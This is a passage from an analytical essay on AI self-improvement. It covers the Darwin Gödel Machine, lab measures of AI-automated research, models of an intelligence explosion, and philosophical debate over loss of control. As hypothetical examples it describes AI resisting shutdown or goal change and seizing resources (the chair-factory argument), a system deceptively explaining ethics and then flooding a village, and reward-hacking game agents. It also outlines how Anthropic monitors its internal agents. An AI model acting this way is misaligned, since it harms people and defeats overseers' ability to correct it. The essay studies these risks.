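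Their own system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces proof with trial and error. It begins with one programming agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection, and having many offspring lowers it.
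2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last rule matters because a change that lowers performance at first can make a later improvement possible. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

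After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to existing software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained features a good engineer might add, such as the ability to view particular lines instead of a whole file, or to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

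These gains look real, although the search somewhat inflated them. Picking the best of many agents on a small test favours lucky ones, and the winner scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used to compare agents but 30.7% on the full test. Zhang and colleagues also note that the SWE-bench tasks were probably in the models' training data. But the first agent and the best one used the same model, so memorised answers alone cannot easily explain the difference between them. The new software also helped a model it had not been developed with, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% with the original software to 59.5%.

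To test whether the process was recursive, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. The agents it produced could get better at programming, but the original agent could not. Progress soon tapered off, and the full system overtook this version, which suggests that improvements did make further improvements easier to produce. This worked because modifying a programming agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that only got better at translating poetry, for example, would not get better at rewriting its code.

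People still fixed much of the Darwin Gödel Machine in advance. The system could not change the model's weights, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. It is also less clear than it seems what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to, because each parent stays in the archive unchanged and the improvement appears in its offspring.

Other systems avoid some of these limits. Two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure that modifies them, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. All three still rely on a language model that somebody else trained.

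This approach needs a quick, reliable test of whether a change helped. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, to improve the software around a research agent after studying the agent's failures. The model gave too much weight to a single case and made sweeping changes, none of which seemed to fix the main problems. Judging a piece of research takes an expert days, so Fable 5 could not try 80 versions and keep the best.

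### AI research as the laboratories measure it

When an AI company uses a model to do research, the work usually improves a different model. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training Luna, a smaller model, and saved researchers several weeks. The work did not improve Sol, and Luna was not Sol's successor. The "self" that improved was OpenAI, which got a model sooner. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety, does not mention Sol's contribution.

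Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research and development (R&D) AI does. It published the results in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of an AI laboratory into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems. Each task gets a level from 0 to 5, which Anthropic writes as AL0 to AL5:

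| Level | The AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| AL0 | None |
| AL1 | Occasional help, such as looking something up |
| AL2, "assists" | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts under close direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the results |
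| AL5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Claude was at AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's measured R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise and approve work at AL4, so Claude did not do that 26% on its own. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so over 64% was at AL3, where Claude does large parts of the task under close direction.

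The increase is too large to dismiss as a rating error, but it may overstate how much Claude improved. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to that level. The index also relies on internal records such as Slack messages, so changes in what staff write down could affect it. Epoch AI calls its own way of rating tasks "quite subjective". According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

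OpenAI uses a milestone instead of a percentage. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive.

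Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify the successful tasks and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. This amount of help is consistent with the claim, since an intern works under direction, but the system is still far from being a researcher who can work alone for days.

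OpenAI also reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. This measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but they also had much more computing power. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

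Both companies reported their own figures, and outsiders have had little chance to check them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report. METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

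Anthropic later gave METR much greater access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on non-public data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, though readers cannot check most of the evidence behind them. Even researchers at both organisations who had access to the evidence were very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

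In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

### An outside test of AI researchers

An outside test can avoid some of these problems by giving an AI a research question and judging the answer. Kirgis and colleagues ran such tests, which they call shadow evaluations, in the summer of 2026. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and researchers who had written the papers graded the results. The findings were not yet public, so the agents could not have memorised them or found them online.

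One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model is given data that differ from what it was built to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

The graders rejected both papers, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

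Feedback from AI reviewers did not help the agents much. The reviewers identified many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents were much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in mainly to fix a software fault, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents also reported their negative results honestly.

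This fits with results on more clearly defined tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered it 15 months later. The right answer in these tasks is already known, whereas in an original project someone has to decide what would count as a right answer.

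Two papers are a very small sample. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. These limitations justify more tests, but they probably do not explain scores this low. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, and Astra came out afterwards.

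The implications of these failures for self-improvement are less clear. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research. Much of that progress may come from improving a known measure, such as training speed, and agents have already beaten human experts at some such tasks. If so, AI could speed up the development of its successors even if it remains poor at open-ended research.

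### A loop without people

In a closed loop, an AI would decide what to improve, do the research, train a successor and judge whether the successor was better. The successor would then do the same. Mint explains that at AL5, an AI would identify a problem, then plan, develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic has not found this in any of the R&D work it measured.

"No human work" can still mean different things. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for about two weeks without anyone writing its modifications, so it was a limited closed loop, but people had supplied the model, the tests and the rules. An AI that also trained its own models would close a much larger loop, though it would still depend on people to make chips and run power stations. Anyone who claims that AI improves itself without people therefore has to specify which work the claim covers, and whether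 the loop would accelerate is a separate question.

People could still oversee a closed loop without doing any of the research. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that would work "under human supervision", but it admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

Close supervision is already difficult at the current level of automation. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that a program checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second program flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases, or one flagged record in 2,000, went to people. The person who "supervises" work at AL4 may therefore approve the result while other programs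 check nearly all the steps.

By autumn 2026, AI products in everyday use could adapt within a session and keep memories. Language models that update their own weights and agents that rewrite their own software had worked in experiments, on tasks that people chose and could score. According to the companies, AI was also doing much of the work that goes into new frontier models, but people still chose the questions and judged the answers. No laboratory had reported an AI system that produced a new frontier model without human work.

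## When would self-improvement become an intelligence explosion?

A closed loop of AI research could speed up, hold a steady pace or slow down. It would lead to an intelligence explosion only if it kept speeding up until AI capability far exceeded the human level. Better AI speeds up the loop by getting more research done, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work and slow it down. Much of the disagreement about an explosion is about which effect is stronger.

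### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this conclusion needs another premise, which Good left unstated: **each success must make the next improvement at least proportionally easier**. His stated premise implies only that one better machine could be built. That machine might need ten years to find a small improvement, and its successor a century to find a smaller one. An AI could therefore take over all AI research without setting off an explosion.

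The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out more carefully. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
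3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise has the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban stops progress. Chalmers supports premise 1 by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it too. Premise 2 relies on the fact that people can usually extend a method that works, for example by improving a learning algorithm.

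Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's argument is missing this premise. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th successor is over 100 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no successor is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original.

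Chalmers thinks denying this thesis is perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, and in his later reply to commentators he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on it. He defends the thesis by arguing that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This shows that a little more ability can decide whether an invention appears at all, but not that the next invention then comes more easily.

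### The simplest model

Chalmers writes "soon" without giving a rate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, adds time to the argument with a single number, r. It is the number of times AI software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles:

A = C^r

- A is the level of the software, measured by how much research the AI can do on a fixed set of computers.
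- C is the cumulative research effort, meaning all the relevant work up to now.
- r is the return to research. A lower r means that improvements get harder to find more quickly.

If AI does all the research, C grows at rate A. The time between doublings then follows in three steps:

1. To double A, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before.
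2. After each doubling, the AI does twice as much work per month.
3. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

When r is 0.8, for example, each doubling requires 2.38 times as much work as the one before, but the AI doing the work is only twice as productive, so the doubling takes 1.19 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

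| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 4.8 months | 25 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 1 month | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |

When r is 2, infinitely many doublings would take about 3.4 months, so the model predicts infinite capability on a definite date. Physical limits rule this out, and r would have to fall to zero as software approached them. Forethought argues that there is no good reason to expect these limits to lie just above the level of the first AI that can automate AI research.

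In the top row, where r is 0.8, progress slows down, but the software still becomes a thousand times better in about two years. A value below 1 rules out an explosion in this model, but it doesn't guarantee that change will be gradual enough for anyone to adapt to it.

The model makes several assumptions:

- AI can do every part of the research.
- The number of computers stays the same.
- Twice as much research labour does twice as much work.
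- Experiments and training runs never hold the research up.
- r does not change.

In practice, companies would probably keep buying computers, which would make an explosion more likely than the model suggests. The model's other assumptions mostly favour an explosion.

### Estimates of r

No AI does all its own research yet, so researchers estimate r from human research by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the study that produced most of the figures below.

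| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| The chess program Stockfish | 0.83 |
| Linear programming, a method for problems such as scheduling | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| The US economy as a whole | 0.25 to 0.32 |

Epoch AI trusts the chess figure most because Stockfish's developers estimate the gain from every update and record how many tests they run on proposed changes. The standard error is 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is still possible. For the other software fields, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement, and they used the number of people publishing papers to approximate effort. The estimate for image recognition ranged from 0.8 to 2.4. It was also based on the computing needed to train a program, whereas the model concerns the computing needed to run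 one.

Forethought first adjusts these estimates upwards because they leave out improvements made after a model's main training. They also count progress that lets existing abilities run on less computing power, but not the appearance of new abilities. Correcting each omission could plausibly double r, which gives a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because growing computing power helped past software research. These adjustments are larger than the gap between most of the estimates and 1, so the data do little to show whether r is above or below 1 for AI research.

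### Can thinking replace experiments?

A million automated AI researchers could have plenty of ideas but too few computers to test them on. In that case, adding more researchers may not speed up progress, just as hiring more cooks does not produce more meals if a restaurant has only one oven.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examine whether research labour can substitute for computing power. If it can, an explosion requires r to be above 1, as in the simple model. If the two are complements, so that each is of little use without the other, an explosion requires research to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

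They looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by using a lot more computing per employee, this suggests that computing and employees can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution measures this, and is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution between it and labour was 2.58, so labour could easily replace it. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its latest models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

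The data, 27 yearly observations, are not enough to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption especially weakens the version based on experiments, because it holds the number of possible experiments constant over the whole period.

In practice, an intelligence explosion depends on whether small experiments are informative enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If this works generally, better software reduces the computing power a useful experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more of them. But if new methods have to be tested near full size, and full size grows with each generation, the growing size of the experiments cancels that gain.

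An automatically written summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes a case between these extremes. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, extra labour affects only the remaining third, which cuts the return to research roughly threefold, to below 1. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets, which would test this far better than company accounts can.

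### Thorstad's objection

The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that this hypothesis "rests on undersupported growth assumptions" and that its leading philosophical defences fail. In a 2022 working paper with the same title, he called the assumptions "implausible". The later word is easier to defend because he only has to find gaps in the case for the growth, rather than evidence that it will stall.

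Economic history gives some support to this kind of doubt. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. But diminishing returns alone do not prevent an explosion. If r is 1.4, each doubling takes 1.64 times as much work as the one before, yet progress still accelerates because the AI doing the work has become twice as productive. Better wheat does not speed up wheat research in this way. The sceptic has to show that returns diminish steeply enough to push r below 1.

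Chalmers had already partly answered doubts about endless growth by arguing that the proportionality thesis only has to hold for one type of AI, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. He also asks opponents to say what obstacle makes the argument break down, and accepts that its supporters have to show that no such obstacle exists.

Thorstad's objection is strongest against confident predictions of a fast explosion, because the estimates of r are too uncertain to justify them. Epoch AI likewise does not regard its data as strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone. The objection is a much weaker reason to ignore the possibility, since the same estimates do not rule it out. The claim Thorstad disputes also includes the word "quickly", which matters because software in the simple model improves without limit even if r is 0.8, so a slow route to superintelligence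 could remain open.

### Growth in what?

Whether growth looks explosive also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as a logarithmic one. For example, if a system's score goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the base-2 logarithm of that score grows steadily, from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 4.

A benchmark that ends at 100% cannot show an explosion. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has no such ceiling, but its scale is also a convention. Cunningham and colleagues convert it into an exponential scale for their calculations, so that each additional point multiplies capability by about 2.7 and a straight line on the index becomes exponential growth.

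Efficiency is easier to interpret because it can be measured in physical units. The amount of computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. "Intelligence" has no agreed unit, so "orders of magnitude more intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

The feedback loop depends on research output, which greater efficiency does not always increase by much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which can yield more research from the same computers or reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering but poor at choosing and revising a line of research. A thousand copies of such an agent would run many more experiments, but people might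 still have to decide which ones were worth running.

An AI can also speed up just one part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process eventually takes no time, the total falls only from 100 hours to 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

The improvements may not spread to other abilities either. Chalmers distinguishes a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, from the capacities people care about, such as doing science, waging war or making peace. Programming ability could grow explosively without the others improving, unless they are correlated with it. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely for tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Such an acceleration would matter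 a great deal for cybersecurity but much less for running a hospital.

### The evidence of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress had already become self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate without more staff or computing power. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- The return to research, which plays the same part as r. They estimate it at about 1, since software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year.
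- The increase in research effort from one additional ECI point, which is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.
- The response of capability to software efficiency, about 6.5 on their exponential scale.

With 1 and 6.5 filled in, the remaining number has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. So switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

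The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be strengthening.

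This calculation is rough, and its inputs could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would mean only about 4% per point. But if the return to research were 2, at the upper end of Forethought's range, the threshold would drop to about 8%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it.

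The average can also hide a recent change. A fourfold gain over 16 points could come from about 3% per point for the first eight and 15% for the last eight, in which case the threshold would already have been reached. There are signs of such a change. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. The companies reported these figures themselves, and none of the figures directly measures how much faster research is going.

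*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "reproduction number", like the one for epidemics, that is above 1 when the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. The speed of progress would not settle whether AI research had passed this threshold. Research could pass it before anyone noticed an acceleration, just as an epidemic with a number above 1 can start with a handful of cases. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are spending more on computers.

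### Forecasts of automated AI research

Early forecasts of this kind turned out badly. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on AI risk, predicted a singularity by 2021, though he had stopped endorsing the estimate long before then. More recent forecasts give probabilities, but for different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
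|---|---|---|
| Experts in a METR study, August 2025 | Growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) triples by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters in the same study | The same | 8% |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | By the end of 2028, an AI exists that could build its own successor autonomously | 60% |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | A software explosion packs more than 3 years of progress into less than 1 | About 60% |
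| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | It packs more than 10 years of progress into less than 1 | About 20% |

Clark's forecast is about automation, and it could come true even if r is 0.5. AI would then do the research, but progress would still slow down unless companies added computers. Participants in the METR study answered questions about speed, and they did so before the developments of 2026. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ask what happens once AI has automated the research, so their 60% is not a forecast of when that will happen. They count only progress from software, and expect more if the supply of computing power is also growing.

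All of these forecasts depend on what people decide to do. In 2010 Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was motivation, because people might choose not to build such systems or might stop others from doing so. Some resistance has already appeared, though often for other reasons. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If further progress needs much more computing power, such opposition could delay an explosion even where the technical conditions are met.

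## What kind of intelligence does the loss-of-control argument assume?

An intelligence explosion would produce very capable AI, but capability alone does not explain why people would lose control of it. Good allowed that an ultraintelligent machine could be docile. The classical argument for loss of control adds claims about the AI's goals, which are meant to show why nobody should count on docility. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control, but the version of the argument that philosophers now discuss comes mainly from Bostrom.

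### A factory that makes chairs

Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of a chair factory and tells it to maximise output. The system can order materials, hire contractors and write software. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The system is far more capable than people at whatever decides a conflict, such as planning, persuasion and engineering. In many versions an intelligence explosion brings it to this level.
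2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis in 2012. If it is true, making the system more intelligent does not replace "more chairs" with something kinder.
3. Most final goals give a system reason to pursue the same few means, a claim known as instrumental convergence. The factory makes fewer chairs if someone turns the system off or changes its goal to tables, and more chairs if the system controls more wood, electricity and computing power. Bostrom's list of such means also includes self-improvement and better technology.
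4. People can turn the system off or change its goal, and they need wood and electricity too. The system therefore has reason to work against them, although it bears them no ill will.
5. Because it is more capable, it wins.

The second step is only the claim that a superintelligent chair-maker is possible. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for moving from this claim to the much stronger one that hostile AI is likely. That criticism is fair when orthogonality is the only support given, but in the full argument the danger is supposed to come from the third step.

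### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through. They reduce it to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

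On one reading, the loss-of-control argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise about superintelligence assumes general intelligence, which is the kind people have, but more of it. Bostrom's superintelligence exceeds people in virtually all domains, including thinking about what is worth doing. The premise about goals assumes instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal a system already has, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. On this reading the argument equivocates, so its conclusion does not follow.

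Müller and Cannon then look for a single sense of "intelligence" that makes both premises true. If both premises refer to general intelligence, orthogonality becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that it was pointless, and a far greater intellect should be able to do the same.

If intelligence is instrumental throughout, it is no longer clear why the system would be dangerous. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the best human players but threatens nobody, because it models only the game. A more dangerous successor would have to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. That requires reasoning about the world outside the game, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. They ask why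 a system capable of this would never consider whether winning matters, and write that the line between the two "seems to be arbitrary".

The same choice arises in the factory. A scheduling program that only assigns orders to machines may be very good at raising output, but it cannot resist its owners, because its model includes neither them nor the off-switch. To avoid being switched off, a system has to understand what its owners want and what they might do. In Müller and Cannon's view, a system with that much understanding could also consider whether anyone needs ten billion chairs.

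They still expect that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and they acknowledge that they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

### Reflecting on a goal and keeping it

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligent system could ask whether its goal was good, but argues that it would still usually keep the goal. To decide whether one goal is better than another, a system needs a standard, and its present goal is the only standard it has while deciding.

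His example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The same reasoning applies directly to the factory. If something prompts the system to consider protecting forests instead of making chairs, it judges both goals by which would lead to more chairs. Keeping the present goal almost always would, so the system keeps it even after long reflection.

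Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopts a new goal, and offer 10^17 paperclips if it does. The maximiser would accept, because giving up its goal would produce more paperclips than keeping it.

This also answers the charge that the line is arbitrary. Müller and Cannon list thoughts that seem to be closed to a superintelligent Go program, such as that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström replies that the program can consider this thought but will reject it, because if "utility" means games won, killing people without affecting that number has a utility of exactly zero. Greater intelligence makes a system less likely to believe false things, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

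Häggström concludes that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, as long as it is broad enough to include reasoning about people and off-switches. If he is right, the argument does not use "intelligence" in two different senses. But he assumes that the system has one fixed final goal and judges everything by it. A person asked to maximise a factory's output would also want to obey the law, please the owners and get home for dinner, and could use any of these aims to criticise the others. An AI whose training gave it several aims might do the same. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not simply see that another goal was worthier. Häggström answered that a system which switched for that reason had never had paperclips as its real final goal. His answer is consistent, but it leaves open whether anyone will build a system with such a goal.

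Southan, Ward and Semler give a different argument against the same step in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail by its own standards, because it no longer has the goal by the time the goal goes unmet. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button, and she does not press it. The wall stays unfinished on the second day, but by then she no longer wants to paint it blue.

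A critic in an online discussion of the paper answers that Marian is irrational when she decides against the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing to prevent it. In the factory case, who is right depends on the exact goal. If the goal is to make as many chairs as possible over the next ten years, deleting it on Monday would mean far fewer chairs, which is a bad result by the goal the system still has on Monday. If the goal is to follow whatever instructions the owners currently give, the system has no reason to stop them from changing those instructions.

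### Knowing what is right without caring

Häggström concedes that his reply could fail if three claims about morality are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three hold. Even if they do, he notes, people might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour human survival.

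In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung examines the last of the three claims. Moral internalism, in its strong form, holds that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 65% accepted or leaned towards the view that objective moral truths exist. If both views are correct and the truths are knowable, a superintelligence would apparently have to be moral.

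Dung thinks this misunderstands internalism, which is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about behaviour. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow any of it, but they say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgements. Similarly, the factory system could explain to the board exactly why it would be wrong to flood a village for hydroelectric power, and then flood it. Internalism implies only that the explanation was insincere.

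His reply to the philosopher Peter Railton is similar. Railton argues that moral learning and other learning may depend on each other, partly because psychopaths also have cognitive deficits. The reply is that even if a superintelligence had to be superb at moral reasoning, it could use that skill to predict people or write ethics papers without caring about the answers. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but a weaker one to the milder claim that learning about people's values tends to instil some of them. Whether it does depends on how training works.

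Some evidence about training does support Dung's side. In reinforcement learning, designers can train a program by trial and error to collect almost any reward they specify. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly for points instead of playing the game properly, and their skill did not correct this pointless target. But Dung acknowledges that nobody knows whether a superintelligence's broad abilities could also develop from training on almost any reward, or whether the comparison applies to systems trained in other ways.

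### Would it pursue power?

Even a system with a fixed and amoral goal is dangerous only if it acts against people. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental convergence combines the claim that resources, technology and survival would be useful with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. He would find a billion dollars useful, for example, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because to him the money is not worth the time and the risk of failure.

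To test the second claim, he imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires somebody has drawn at random from all possible desires. He then works out which choices those desires would favour. In a single choice between two actions, neither is more likely than the other to be the one Sia prefers, whatever the actions are. When one choice leads to another, some biases appear:

- Sia tends to keep her desires. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can choose between prizes A and B, and if she changes them, she will end up with A. There are three possible outcomes, and keeping her desires leaves two of them open. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.
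- She tends to keep options open. If she sees five prizes on five successive days and may take only one, the chance that the first is her favourite is one in five, so she waits four times out of five.
- She somewhat prefers actions whose results are more predictable.

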